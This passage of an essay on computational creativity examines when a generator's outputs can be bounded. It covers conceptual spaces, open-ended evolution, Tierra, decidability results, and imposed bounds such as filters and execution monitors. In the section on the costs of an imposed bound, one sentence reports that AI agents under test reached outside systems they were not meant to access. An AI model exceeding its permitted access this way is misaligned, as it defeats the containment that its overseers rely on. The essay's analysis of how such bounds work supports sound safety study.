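Suppose the six-atom program can switch between moving end atoms and adding bonds, and can also adopt any R. Neither operation disconnects a graph, so the program is bounded by the 26,704 connected graphs and cannot produce the 6,064 graphs made of separate pieces. If the meta-level can also arrive at "break a bond", this bound fails, because breaking the bond between atoms 3 and 4 cuts the chain in two. A program that can both add and break bonds can reach all 32,768 graphs.

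Another example is a theorem prover that may delete axioms but never add any. Its outputs are bounded by the set of theorems of the original theory, for the reason given above.

The second half of the thesis, like the first, therefore needs a condition. A generator that changes its own rules can have an informative bound, provided someone can specify which search rules it might adopt and show that all of them keep its outputs within the bound. If the meta-level can arrive at any search mapping over P, no bound smaller than P holds, because for every smaller set, some mapping leads outside it.

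### Transformation as a change in the odds

All of this assumes that conceptual spaces have acceptability rules. Luke and Cronin (2026), in *Transformation Is All You Need*, drop them. Benzene, they argue, was not invalid for Kekulé. It was too unusual an idea for him to be likely to see. In their model each creator explores a space that has a topology, by which they mean roughly a rule that gives the probability of discovering each artefact, given the artefacts the creator already knows:

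P(r | artefacts known so far), for each artefact r in the space

(Here P stands for probability, not Ritchie's outer set.) An artefact close to the known ones may be likely, and an exotic one may be very unlikely.

Transformation is then a search among topologies. A creator who is stuck, like a writer with writer's block, looks for another way of organising the space that brings distant ideas within reach. The creator judges a topology by the value and novelty of the artefacts found with it so far. Luke and Cronin accept this picture of two levels, search within a topology and search among topologies, but think the second is probably much slower and has a different standard of success. They distinguish changing topology, which reveals ideas one had overlooked, from changing one's values, which means accepting ideas one used to reject.

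This account replaces Boden's "could not" with "was unlikely to". Suppose a creator's topology gives the ring one chance in a million at each attempt, and a new topology gives it one chance in ten. In a thousand attempts, the creator has about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the ring under the old topology and is almost certain to produce it under the new one. The transformation greatly changes any forecast, but it leaves the bounds unchanged because the old topology made the ring improbable without excluding it. The definition does allow a topology to give some artefact a probability of exactly zero, which excludes that artefact until the topology changes.

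Both accounts fit the historical record. No chemist drew the ring for years, as one would expect whether the rules forbade it or it was merely very improbable. Luke and Cronin offer a framework but report no experiment that would distinguish the two accounts. The question is easier for a program, because its designer can check whether any sequence of steps leads to a ring, as in the six-atom example.

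Their model also lets creators pass topologies to one another, as when a teacher suggests thinking of negotiation as problem solving. This complicates the proof in the previous section, because if a generator can adopt search rules from other generators, M must include everything they might send. It is then not enough for a designer to examine only the generator's own meta-level.

Luke and Cronin want their field to concentrate on transformation, which they say has been neglected. Of 755 papers at the field's main conference between 2010 and 2025, they found only 37 that discussed transformation more than in passing. But they concede that it may be of little use to AI. If people need new perspectives mainly because of their limited memory and their biases, computers might gain little from imitating them, since computers may have these limits to a much smaller degree.

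### Transformation as a change of axioms

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, keep the rules but rank them. Their model draws on Thomas Kuhn's history of science, in which long periods of routine work end in a crisis and a change of basic principles. They represent a scientific field as a network of constraints with no loops, in which an arrow runs from each constraint to any constraint it depends on. Constraints that depend on no others are axioms, and the rest are rules.

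They define the transformative potential of a constraint as the number of other constraints that depend on it, directly or through a chain of arrows. Their theorem is that in any network with at least one rule, the constraint with the greatest potential is always an axiom. Any rule depends on some other constraint, u. The rule and everything that depends on it also depend on u, so u has more dependents than the rule. If u is not an axiom, the same argument leads to a constraint with still more dependents. Because the network is finite and has no loops, this process must end at an axiom.

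One of their examples is ancient astronomy. If planetary predictions depend on a model of circles upon circles, and that model depends on the axiom that the Earth is at the centre, then the axiom has a potential of two, the model has a potential of one, and the predictions have a potential of zero. Moving the Sun to the centre meant reworking everything that depended on the old axiom. Similarly, when Einstein gave up absolute time, the formula for momentum had to change from mv to mv/√(1 − v²/c²).

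The theory measures Boden's difference between a tweak and a transformation by counting the constraints that depend on the one being changed. This count, the potential, does not measure how many artefacts the change lets in. Suppose there are three constraints on the six atoms: "connected" (26,704 graphs), "tree" (1,296) and "unbranched chain" (360). Every chain is a tree and every tree is connected, so "connected" is the axiom, with two dependents, and "tree" has one. If Kekulé relaxes "tree", he changes a constraint with a potential of one, whether he admits a single extra graph or all 3,660 graphs with one ring. The potential is more useful for maintaining a bound, because it is the number of other rules someone has to check again after a change.

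Schapiro and colleagues begin with a formal language, which is a set of strings. They define every constraint as a subset of the language and every artefact as one of its strings together with some labels. Modifying an axiom replaces one subset with another but leaves the language unchanged, so the language remains an outer bound on the strings that artefacts can use. They require only that some program could list all the strings in the language. For some languages of this kind, no program can reliably recognise the strings that do not belong, so the bound may be one that nobody can fully check.

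Schapiro and colleagues say that their model may best suit formal subjects such as mathematics and computer science. They also say that it explains why a past discovery was so transformative, but doesn't reconstruct how anyone made it. They sketch a system in which a language model would propose an idea together with the matching change to the network. If such a system worked as they hope, an outsider could read each change of rules before anyone relied on its consequences.

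### Whether anyone can test the hypothesis

Boden's readers commonly credit her with the hypothesis that the highest form of creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. In *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, Ritchie (2006) asked how an experiment might refute it, and concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were too vague to support falsifiable claims. He added that this need not stop anyone from writing creative programs.

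A critic can usually define the space after seeing the work. The critic can describe Palladio's style narrowly, so that an impressive villa breaks its rules, or broadly, so that a dull one counts as exploration. No villa could then refute the hypothesis. According to Schapiro and colleagues, Ritchie's 2006 paper listed five things that a definition of a space should make possible: placing an artefact in it, rating two artefacts for similarity, working out a space from examples, generating a new artefact, and revising the space to include a given one. A definition that did all this before the villa existed would leave the critic less freedom.

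Ritchie later defined transformation as a revision that changes the acceptability mapping. This definition is exact, but it does not limit transformation to important changes. Admitting one worthless ring would count as a transformation, which makes it hard to believe the hypothesis that transformation is the highest form of creativity.

A claim about bounds avoids much of this trouble. Testing the claim "This program will never draw a disconnected graph" requires no judgement about greatness or style, and a single disconnected graph would refute it. Establishing it requires a proof from the program's rules rather than observation alone, because a program that draws only connected graphs for a year may still draw a disconnected one the next day.

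### Whether a system must know its own rules

For transformation, Wiggins also requires that the creator be "in some sense aware" of the rules it is applying. It has to explore the space of possible rule sets, so it must be able to express its own R and T in the meta-language. If a new rule arises by lucky accident, he would call the result "serendipitous" creativity, not transformation. He likens the awareness he requires to the self-awareness that people often cite as the difference between an artist and a craftsperson.

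The argument supports a weaker condition than awareness. To search among rule sets, a system needs its rules in a form it can alter and a way of getting from one rule set to another. AARON failed the first requirement because it had no entry for the number of arms. Karl Sims's image program meets both, because its mutations cut up and recombine the code that draws the pictures. The program has no representation of what the code means, so its search is blind. But the seven items listed for the meta-level do not exclude blind search, since T<sub>L</sub> can be any procedure that leads from some rule sets to others. Wiggins adds the awareness condition to the formalism rather than deriving it from the formalism.

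Bundy's commentary helps separate self-reflection from transformation. He thought written, declarative rules had an advantage because a program can both follow and edit them, and that this advantage disappeared entirely in systems that do not use symbols, including neural networks. In his own work on proof planning, a program reasons about which proof methods might suit a problem while it searches for the proof. It can therefore reflect on what it is doing without changing any axiom. Transformation can also occur without reflection, as in Sims's program. *Aspects of Self-awareness*, by Linkola, Kantosalo and colleagues, treats self-awareness in creative systems as several abilities that a system may combine in different ways, which also suggests that a single yes-or-no condition is too coarse.

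The condition makes no difference to bounds. A rule change allows the same artefacts whether it came from a copying error or the system made it on purpose, and M has to include both kinds of change. It helps if the designer can read the rules, whether or not the system can. A network that learns by adjusting millions of numbers changes its search rules without stating them in a form anyone can read, which makes M much harder to describe.

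### Higher levels

If the meta-level is a search with its own rules, a further level could search among those rules, and so on. Wiggins raised this possibility but left it for later work. *Generative Creativity*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Sussex, points out that transformation involves exploration because it has to construct new concepts, and asks whether transformation is simply exploration or whether the two have a common foundation.

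The outer set P still bounds the outputs however many levels are added. A third level can only choose among second levels, which can only choose among triples, and every triple draws from P. Smaller bounds may not hold when a level is added. Suppose the six-atom program's meta-level can choose only between moving end atoms and adding bonds, so its graphs are always connected. A third level that can add "break a bond" to those choices removes that guarantee, even though the two levels below it work as before.

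Every program has a highest level, whose rules stay fixed while it runs. One can describe the whole program as a single search whose states are pairs, each consisting of the current rules and the artefacts made so far. Every step, including a change of rules, follows the fixed rules. A program that is transformational at the level of artefacts is therefore exploratory at the level of pairs. The thesis that only exploratory generators can be bounded has to specify a level, or it will apply to every program or to none, depending on how one describes them. If a program can rewrite all of its own code, the highest fixed level is the computer that runs it, and the only guaranteed bound is the set of outputs the computer can produce.

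## Whether the set of all possibilities can be listed beforehand

A generator's outputs stay inside the outer set however often it changes its rules, provided someone can describe that set before the generator runs. Wiggins assumed as an axiom that such a set exists. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and two French mathematicians, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, argue that nobody can describe such a set in advance for living things. If their argument also applied to programs, even this weakest bound would no longer hold.

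### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, begins with a case where the possibilities are easy to describe. Seven balls roll on a billiard table. Each has a position and a momentum, and the edges of the table limit the positions. Physicists call the set of all possible combinations of positions and momenta a phase space, and it serves as an outer set. Newton's laws fix the balls' path through it. The path may be chaotic and impossible to forecast, but it never leaves the phase space. Quantum mechanics leaves the result of a single measurement open, but it also fixes the set of possible results.

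Kauffman's argument that evolution is different has six steps:

1. A screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses. Someone can drive a screw with it, open a can of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick to spear fish and then rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch.
2. The uses have no natural order. A program can work through the whole numbers by adding 1 each time, but no such rule leads from one use to the next.
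3. Therefore no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver.
4. The parts of an organism have uses too. The use of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping helps to keep the animal alive. The noise it makes is a side effect.
5. Natural selection acts on the whole organism, so it can favour any inherited change that gives some part a helpful new use.
6. A theory of evolution has to describe these uses, so its phase space keeps changing in ways that nobody can state beforehand. Without a phase space nobody can write equations of motion, and so no law entails the course of evolution.

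Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, illustrate the later steps with the swim bladder, the organ that lets a fish float at a steady depth. On their account, water entered the lungs of some lungfish, leaving a sac of air and water that evolved into a swim bladder. The new organ was also a new habitat, so a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only in swim bladders. The three researchers think nobody could name every change of use like the lung's that might occur in humans over the next three million years, since nobody could name all the environments involved or know that the list was complete.

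Longo and colleagues hold that in evolution we don't know what *can* happen, whereas someone who throws a die at least knows the six possible results. Without a known set of outcomes, they argue, we can't assign probabilities, so their claim is about bounds as well as forecasts.

They deny that anyone can state the space of biological functions in advance, or that any law entails the path evolution takes. But they accept that physics may explain how an existing heart works, and that a space can be described even when its size varies. The number of particles in a gas may change, for example, but physicists know what properties any extra particle could have.

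One of their own examples is a biological space that can be described exactly. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types, so there are 20<sup>200</sup> possible chains of length 200, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>260</sup>. Kauffman calculates that the universe would need 10<sup>39</sup> times its lifetime to make each of them once. Yet the next protein of that length is certain to be one of them, although we can't state beforehand everything it might be good for.

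### A gap in the argument

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, because things without a natural order can still be listed. For example, a program could print every finite string of letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Any use that someone can describe in English would eventually appear, but the program couldn't separate the strings that describe real uses from the rest.

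A set can bound the uses without listing them exactly. For example, the set of everything expressible in a finite string contains every use that anyone can describe, but it excludes nothing. So the argument gives a good reason to doubt that an informative bound on uses exists, and a weaker reason to doubt that any bound exists.

Longo and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they think describing a new function may require new names and meanings. Before the telephone, "she hung up on him" was a possible string of English words, but it did not describe ending a call. A list of all such strings would have included the sentence but not its later meaning.

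### Novelty relative to a description

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms and let them evolve, have had to decide what counts as new in a system whose code they wrote. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) defines novelty relative to a model, which is an observer's description of the system, and a meta-model, which is the set of concepts available for building such descriptions. The paper compares the meta-model to the key of a map, which lists the symbols the map can use.

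In one classification, a novelty is a variation if the existing model of the system already covers it, as when a variable changes from 4 to 5. It is an innovation if the model has to change but its concepts suffice, as when a variable modelled as a whole number becomes 0.5. It is an emergence if the observer needs a new concept, as when single cells first combine into a multicellular organism and the description needs another level. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, uses the same three categories but calls them exploratory, expansive and transformational, which is closer to Boden's terms. His examples include simulated creatures that evolve new ways of moving.

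| Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Example | Closest equivalent in the terms used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Exploratory | Limbs of a new length | A new artefact in the same conceptual space; R and the outer set stay as they were |
| Innovation | Expansive | Legs, where creatures had only slithered | A change to R within the same outer set |
| Emergence | Transformational | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground | A larger outer set replaces the old one |

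The search rules, T, have no row of their own, and Taylor's analysis of evolution suggests why. He describes thirteen routes by which organisms can keep evolution going, such as altering how their genes mutate, how genes produce bodies, or which bodies survive in a given environment. The first two of these examples change something like T, and the third changes something closer to E. He concludes that all thirteen keep organisms moving around a space of possible forms without enlarging it.

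The match with R is looser than it appears in the table. R is a rule for accepting artefacts, whereas a model is somebody's description of what a system does, and the description may be wrong. For example, an observer who has seen only the starting chain of the six-atom program that adds bonds might describe the program as one that draws trees. When the first ring appeared, the observer would have to change the model, although the program's rules would be the same as before. Taylor makes the same point about nature, saying that the extra space that flight opened up was always there in the laws of physics and chemistry, and that the novelty revealed a deficiency in the model.

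Taylor and Banzhaf's group disagree about which model to judge novelty against. Banzhaf and colleagues use the current model, so the first multicellular organism counts as an emergence but later ones do not, because the concept is already available. Taylor uses the model someone held when the system started, so later cases count as well. His convention suits questions about bounds better, since a bound set in advance may not be revised when something unexpected appears. Unlike Banzhaf's group, Taylor also counts endless exploration as open-ended, because even a finite space may be too large for evolution to visit in full within the lifetime of the universe.

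### What a finite computer can do

A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible memory states, so every state it will ever be in can in principle be listed beforehand. Longo and colleagues do not dispute this, and remark that the discrete spaces of computer science are "even more strictly pre-given" than those of physics. Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that a system with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, is not strictly open-ended. At best it is effectively open-ended, meaning that it is still far from exhausting its possible states.

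Finite memory can give an informative bound on the level that entities in a simulation can reach. Banzhaf and colleagues assume that several entities combine to form one entity at the next level up, and that no two entities share parts. If ten combine each time, a level-1 entity contains 10 basic units and a level-*k* entity contains 10<sup>*k*</sup>. A memory with room for 60,000 units can therefore hold a level-4 entity (10,000 units) but not a level-5 one (100,000). Someone can know this before the simulation starts, without knowing what any of the entities will look like.

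A list of states usually doesn't answer the questions people have. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. A ten-by-ten grid has 2<sup>100</sup> states. People who watch the game talk about "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, but the rules and the number of states don't describe them. In *Open-Endedness*, Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016) classify gliders as emergent because the observer had to add a new level to their model while the code stayed fixed. They doubt that such a simulation could keep producing emergences, because its fixed code cannot directly use the higher-level objects an observer notices.

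John Searle held that functions are never part of a thing's physics and that observers assign them, a view that *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) quotes and criticises. But Kauffman thinks the heart's function is real, because without pumping there would be no animal. On either view, a list of physical states isn't enough to identify a function. Searle would add an observer's interests, and Kauffman would add the whole organism and its surroundings.

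### Tierra's parasites

Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built around 1990, supports part of each side's argument. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves inside a shared memory. In Ray's early experiments, the memory held 60,000 instructions, drawn from a set of 32. He started with one program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory and copied itself there. Random mutations altered the copies. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had no copying routine. They could not reproduce alone, so they ran a neighbour's copying routine, and Ray called them parasites.

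Each instruction is one of 32 and takes five bits to store, so the memory of 60,000 instructions holds 300,000 bits and has 2<sup>300,000</sup> possible contents, a number with 90,309 digits. The state of the simulated processors adds to this, but the total is still finite. There are 32<sup>45</sup> strings of 45 instructions, about 5.4 × 10<sup>67</sup>, and the parasite is one of them. In a model whose only concept is a string of instructions, the parasite's arrival was a variation, and anyone could have given a bound that included it before Ray started the system.

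An ecologist would describe the same event differently. If her model contained only programs that copy themselves unaided, she would have to add a new type of organism. If she had no concept of one organism living off another, she would have to add that too, which makes the event an emergence. She also couldn't have found the parasite by inspecting the string, because its 45 instructions are inert without a host, just as a screwdriver can't serve as a spear without the stick.

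Ray also protected his programs by letting each one write only to its own blocks of memory, so, mutations aside, no program could damage another's code. This bound was informative and it held, but it did not prevent programs from exploiting one another. They could still read and run each other's instructions, and the parasites depended on this.

Once someone has the concept of a parasite, the finite description becomes more useful. Given a precise definition, each possible content of the memory either includes a parasite or does not. More generally, any property of the memory's contents picks out some subset of the 2<sup>300,000</sup> possibilities, and there are only finitely many subsets. The one for "includes a parasite" was there from the start, with nothing to mark it as interesting. What Tierra's designer lacked was the question, and if he had thought of it he could have tried to prove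 an answer. (If memory were unlimited, some such questions would have no general method of solution.)

Tierra is a rather easy system to cover with a finite description. In an earlier paper, *Creativity in Evolution* (2001), Taylor called the innovations seen in systems of this sort "generally fairly restricted", and he later described Tierra's environment as very impoverished. Its instructions have only the effects that the simulated processor gives them, whereas physical objects have properties in many domains at once. Taylor imagines adding a cam to one of two meshed cogwheels, so that it pushes a rod against a metal sheet and makes a regular sound. A model that covered only rotation could not describe this sound. He thinks that most simulated evolution lacks parts with properties in several domains, and so misses one of the main routes to transformational novelty.

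### Outputs and what people do with them

Suppose a program designs screwdrivers, and each design is a list of measurements. Its last step rejects any design longer than 20 centimetres. Then no output will exceed 20 centimetres, even if the program changes every other rule. Kauffman's argument gives no reason to doubt this, because checking a length doesn't require a list of uses.

The argument does cast doubt on a similar claim, that nobody will be able to use one of these screwdrivers to reach more than 20 centimetres further. Someone could tie the screwdriver to a stick and reach further than that. To bound the effects of an output, one has to describe both the output and everything it might combine with, which nobody can do for a tool on sale to the public.

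Some software acts only on surroundings that its designer has described in full. Tierra's programs ran on a simulated computer and their instructions did nothing outside it, so the finite set of states covered their effects too. Taylor suggests that designers could make simulated evolution richer by connecting it to the internet, for instance by letting stock-trading agents discover new sources of data. The set of orders such an agent can send would still be easy to describe, because the exchange accepts only certain formats. But the orders' effect on the market would depend on other traders, whom the designer has not described.

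So the objection fails if the bound is on a software generator's outputs, but it has real force if the bound is on their effects in the world. It applies equally to both of Boden's kinds of generator. Even if the screwdriver program kept all its rules fixed and only explored, people would still find uses for its designs that nobody had listed. The thesis that exploratory generators can be bounded is therefore plausible only if it is about their outputs.

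## Which bounds can be proved and which must be imposed

Suppose a bound only has to cover a generator's outputs, and someone has described exactly which outputs are unwanted. Let G be the set of everything the generator can produce and B the set of unwanted outputs. The question is whether the two sets have no member in common:

G ∩ B = ∅ ?

If the answer is yes, every output lies outside B, and the set of everything outside B is an informative bound.

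A question of this kind is decidable if one procedure always stops with the right answer for every generator and every set of unwanted outputs in a given class. It is undecidable if no such procedure exists. Even then, it may be possible to prove the answer for one particular generator, which is often enough.

If G is finite, one can test every output, as with the 32,768 bond graphs on six atoms, though for chess this would take far too long. If a generator can write texts of any length, testing every output is impossible, and whether another method exists depends on the kind of rules that describe G and B.

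### Finite-state rules

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol it writes takes it to a next state. It has no other memory. Take a drum machine that writes hits (h) and rests (r) and builds its patterns from two blocks, hr and hrr, in any order and any number of times. Three states are enough:

- A is the start, and also the point after a hit and two rests. A hit must come next, and it leads to B.
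- B is the point after a hit. A rest must come next, and it leads to C.
- C is the point after a hit and one rest. Another rest leads to A, and a hit leads to B.

A pattern can end in A or C.

A second machine can detect two hits in a row. It is in state 0 if the last symbol wasn't a hit and state 1 if it was, and it moves permanently to state 2 once two hits occur together. When both machines run together, they start in the pair of states (A, 0). A hit leads to (B, 1), a rest then leads to (C, 0), and the next symbol leads back to (A, 0) or (B, 1). Only three of the nine possible pairs ever occur, and none includes state 2. This short search proves that none of the infinitely many patterns contains two hits in a row.

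If the neighbour instead objects to two rests in a row, the same kind of search reaches the alarm after the three symbols hrr, which form an offending pattern.

Two machines with m and n states have at most m × n pairs of states, so the search always ends. The question is therefore decidable when finite-state rules describe both G and B.

### Grammars

A finite-state machine can't check that every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing one. It would have to store the number of open brackets, and that number has no limit. A context-free grammar can describe such texts. Each of its rules replaces one symbol with a string, regardless of what surrounds the symbol. Balanced brackets need only one such symbol, S, which can be replaced with "(S)S" or with nothing. The basic syntax of most programming languages is roughly context-free.

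If G has a context-free grammar and B is finite-state, the question is still decidable. An algorithm can check, for each grammar symbol and each pair of states of the watching machine, whether the symbol can produce a text that takes the machine from the first state to the second. Suppose B is the set of texts with an odd number of brackets. The watching machine has two states, "even" and "odd", and each bracket switches it between them. Since S can produce the empty text, it can take the machine from even to even and from odd to odd. Replacing S with "(S)S" adds two brackets, whose switches cancel out, so it adds no new pairs. No text from S takes the machine from even to odd, so every balanced text has an even number of brackets.

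Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, use the same procedure but want the opposite answer. The ways of filling the blanks in a half-written program form a finite-state set, which should contain a legal program. With 100 grammar symbols and 50 machine states, there are 250,000 combinations of one symbol and two states, so their method examines only combinations it has already found to produce some text. On C++, JSON and descriptions of molecules, it made nearly all outputs syntactically valid and raised the share that also worked by up to 7 per cent, while generation took less than twice as long on average.

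If B also needs a context-free grammar, the question becomes undecidable. The usual proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post showed in 1946 to have no general method of solution. The puzzle starts with a set of dominoes, each with one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to lay dominoes in a row, using as many copies of each as needed, so that the top and the bottom read the same. For example, if domino 1 has "a" over "ab" and domino 2 has "ba" over "a", then both halves read "aba" when the dominoes are laid in the order 1, 2.

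One grammar produces every text that lists a row of dominoes by number, last one first, and then gives the letters along the top. For the dominoes above, that text is "21:aba". The numbers and the strings match up like nested brackets, so the grammar is context-free. A second grammar does the same for the bottom letters, and it can also produce "21:aba". The two grammars have a text in common exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No procedure can always tell whether such a puzzle has a solution, so no procedure can always tell whether two context-free grammars overlap.

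### Arbitrary programs

If G can come from any program, the question is undecidable even when B contains a single text. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Take any program M and any input x, and build a generator in two steps:

1. Run M on x without printing anything.
2. If M stops, print "hh".

This generator prints the unwanted text, "hh", if M stops and otherwise prints nothing. Anyone who could always decide whether a generator will ever print "hh" could therefore decide whether M stops.

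Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider make the same point about computer security in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). One of their examples is the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector of a hard disk, the part that a computer reads first when it starts. No procedure can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will obey this rule. One can work through all of a program's possible runs, a little further each time, and eventually find a violation if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

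Many programs are easy to prove safe. A program with no instruction for writing to the disk will never write to the boot sector, and the tree-moving search will never draw a ring. A checker that always stops can also accept a smaller class of programs than intended. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that programs must eventually stop. No checker can decide this for every program, but one can test whether a program stops within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, which leaves a finite number of cases to try. This checker wrongly rejects a program that stops after 101 steps.

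Whether a bound can be proved depends as much on the description of B as on the generator. Suppose a generator can write rows of hits of any length, and a row of n hits is unwanted if a given program M stops within n steps. Any single row is easy to test by running M for n steps. But the generator can produce an unwanted row exactly when M eventually stops, so no procedure can decide for every M whether the generator can produce one.

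| Rules for G | B is finite-state | B is context-free | B is any set with a test that always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of outputs | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Finite-state | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any program | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

These results assume unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many memory states, so in principle one could follow each of its possible runs until a state repeats. Tierra's memory has 2<sup>300,000</sup> possible contents, too many for anyone to check. A proof about a real program therefore usually has to rely on some specific feature of how that program works.

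### Fixed and changing rules

The table doesn't cover whether the rules change. Boden's distinction and the line between decidable and undecidable questions divide generators in different ways, and there are examples of all four combinations.

| | A general check exists | No general check exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules stay fixed** | The drum machine | A program that prints every program that eventually stops |
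| **Rules change** | A system that switches among finite-state rule sets of limited size | A system that can adopt finite-state rule sets without any limit on size |

The program at the top right works in rounds. In round n it runs each of the first n programs, ordered by length and then alphabetically, for n steps, and prints those that stop. Its rules never change, so it only explores. Yet no procedure can determine for every program whether it will be printed, since that would solve the halting problem. Some exclusions are easy to prove. For example, a program consisting of one endless loop will never be printed. But for any system of axioms that proves only truths, there is some program that will never be printed although the axioms can't prove this. Otherwise we could settle every case by waiting until the program was either printed or proved never to be.

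At the bottom left, suppose the drum machine can replace its own rules with those of any machine with at most four states. (The original needs a fourth state for patterns it rejects.) For two symbols and a fixed starting state, there are 4<sup>8</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup> = 1,048,576 such machines. The union of finitely many finite-state sets is also finite-state, so the question about G and B stays decidable.

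The answer may still be useless, because one of the million machines allows every pattern and so the union excludes nothing. The designer has to check each machine against the neighbour's objection and remove those that fail. This means checking about 12 pairs of states per machine, which a laptop can do easily. The drum machine can then change its rules any number of times without producing two hits in a row.

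This assumes that each pattern follows one rule set from start to finish. Suppose one set allows only repetitions of hr and another only repetitions of rh. Neither allows two hits in a row, but a machine that writes rh and then switches to the first set can write hr next, producing rhhr. To cover such switches, the designer can join all the permitted machines into one, with extra arrows wherever a switch is possible. The combined machine still has finitely many states, so the same search finds the fault.

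Without the limit on size, the guarantee no longer holds. A rule set that allows exactly one pattern is finite-state, but longer patterns need more states. If the system can keep adopting such sets, their union may contain every possible pattern. Programs can also be encoded as strings of h and r, so the system could adopt one set for each program that stops, and the limits of its outputs would then be undecidable, as they are for the printout.

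Requiring every new finite-state rule set to pass the test against B before it takes effect restores the guarantee. As long as no pattern combines rules from two sets, no output falls in B, however large the sets become, and nobody has to list the sets beforehand.

### Imposing a bound

Proving that G avoids B requires knowledge of the generator's rules, while imposing a bound requires control over the route its outputs take. A bound can be imposed by putting a test between the generator and everyone else, like the length check on the screwdriver designs, and releasing only what passes. The test must always finish, and there must be no way for outputs to bypass it or for the generator to alter it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the generator works, so it holds whether the generator explores or keeps transforming its rules, and even if nobody understands it.

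A typed output channel achieves the same thing without rejecting anything. If a program can control a heating system only by sending a whole number from 15 to 25, it can never set the temperature to 40 degrees, whatever code it runs. A restricted interface gives the program only a short list of operations. An assistant might, for example, be able to draft emails but have no command for sending them. Masking also imposes a bound, by enforcing correctness as each token is generated, and its guarantee doesn't depend on what the language model has learnt.

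Hamlen and colleagues compare such measures with proofs. Their execution monitor runs alongside a program and intervenes when the next action would break a rule. It can protect the boot sector from every program, even though no one can tell beforehand which programs would attack it. This works because the monitor only has to examine the next action, whereas predicting an attack means considering every future action of the program. A program-rewriter builds the same protection into the program before it runs, for instance by adding a check before every step.

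Where a proof is available, it does not slow the program down, and it reveals faults before anyone relies on the program. A monitor does slow the program down and may stop it halfway through a job, and someone may then have to undo the work already done.

Monitors also can't enforce every kind of rule. They can prevent an action but can't make a program finish, so a bound enforced this way never guarantees useful output. They can't enforce a rule that compares two runs either. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a secret file in a directory weren't there. One run doesn't show whether the program would have acted differently without the file. But if an interface leaves the file out of every directory listing, the program has nothing to react to. Restricting a program's inputs may therefore keep information from influencing it when filtering its outputs can't.

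### The costs of an imposed bound

A filter can guarantee the property it tests, but that may not be the property that matters. Suppose the six-atom search can reach all 26,704 connected graphs and a chemist wants only trees. A filter that accepts any graph in which no atom has more than two bonds passes 420 graphs, of which 360 are unbranched chains and 60 are rings of six. The rings are not trees and should have been rejected. The filter also rejects the 936 trees that have branches, which the chemist wanted.

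A better filter passes only molecules with exactly five bonds. Six atoms need at least five bonds to be connected, and any further bond closes a ring, so the filter passes all 1,296 trees and nothing else. The test can be both simple and exact because having no rings is a simple property.

For some properties, no exact test can exist. For example, a client may want only those of a generator's programs that never delete a file. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so a filter that always stops and never passes a program that could delete a file must also reject some that never would. It might reject every program that contains a delete instruction, including those in which that instruction can never run.

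*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), which concerns rules about how information flows through programs, distinguishes security from transparency. An enforcement mechanism is secure if everything it lets through is safe, and transparent if it leaves the behaviour of safe programs unchanged. Security alone is easy to achieve, since a mechanism that replaces every program with one that does nothing is secure, but it is hard to also keep most of the behaviour one wanted.

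Filtering can also waste a lot of work. If a generator picked bond graphs at random from the full 32,768, only about one in 25 would be a tree and pass the filter. For rarer properties, a filter may pass nothing for a very long time. Mündler and colleagues avoid this problem because their check can also construct a legal completion, which the program inserts after rejecting 100 of the model's proposals in a row.

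A bound proved from a description of a test environment holds for the environment itself only if the description is accurate. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism that lacks the computing power to prevent a violation from one that never observes the relevant events, and a better test for violations cannot fix the second problem. A proof that a filter works therefore assumes that the filter covers every route out. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems they were not meant to be able to access.

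### Searching without touching the unwanted

An output filter can't prevent harm caused by testing a candidate. A robot trying out new ways of walking may break a leg on a bad one, even if nobody releases that walking program. Ecoffet and colleagues called this the problem of selective discovery. They asked how a search could find desirable candidates without evaluating catastrophic ones, and what the search would give up by avoiding them.

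Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses features in which candidates should differ, and the algorithm divides the possible combinations into niches. It keeps the best candidate found so far in each niche and breeds new candidates from them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested reusing the set-up of an earlier project that evolved pictures, with a niche for each kind of object that an image classifier could recognise. A search would receive lists of wanted and unwanted niches. It would have to reach high scores in the wanted niches without ever finding a high-scoring picture for an unwanted one, and the designer could influence only which candidates reproduce.

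They also described a simpler version, in which a search for new behaviour must find as many different ways of moving as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

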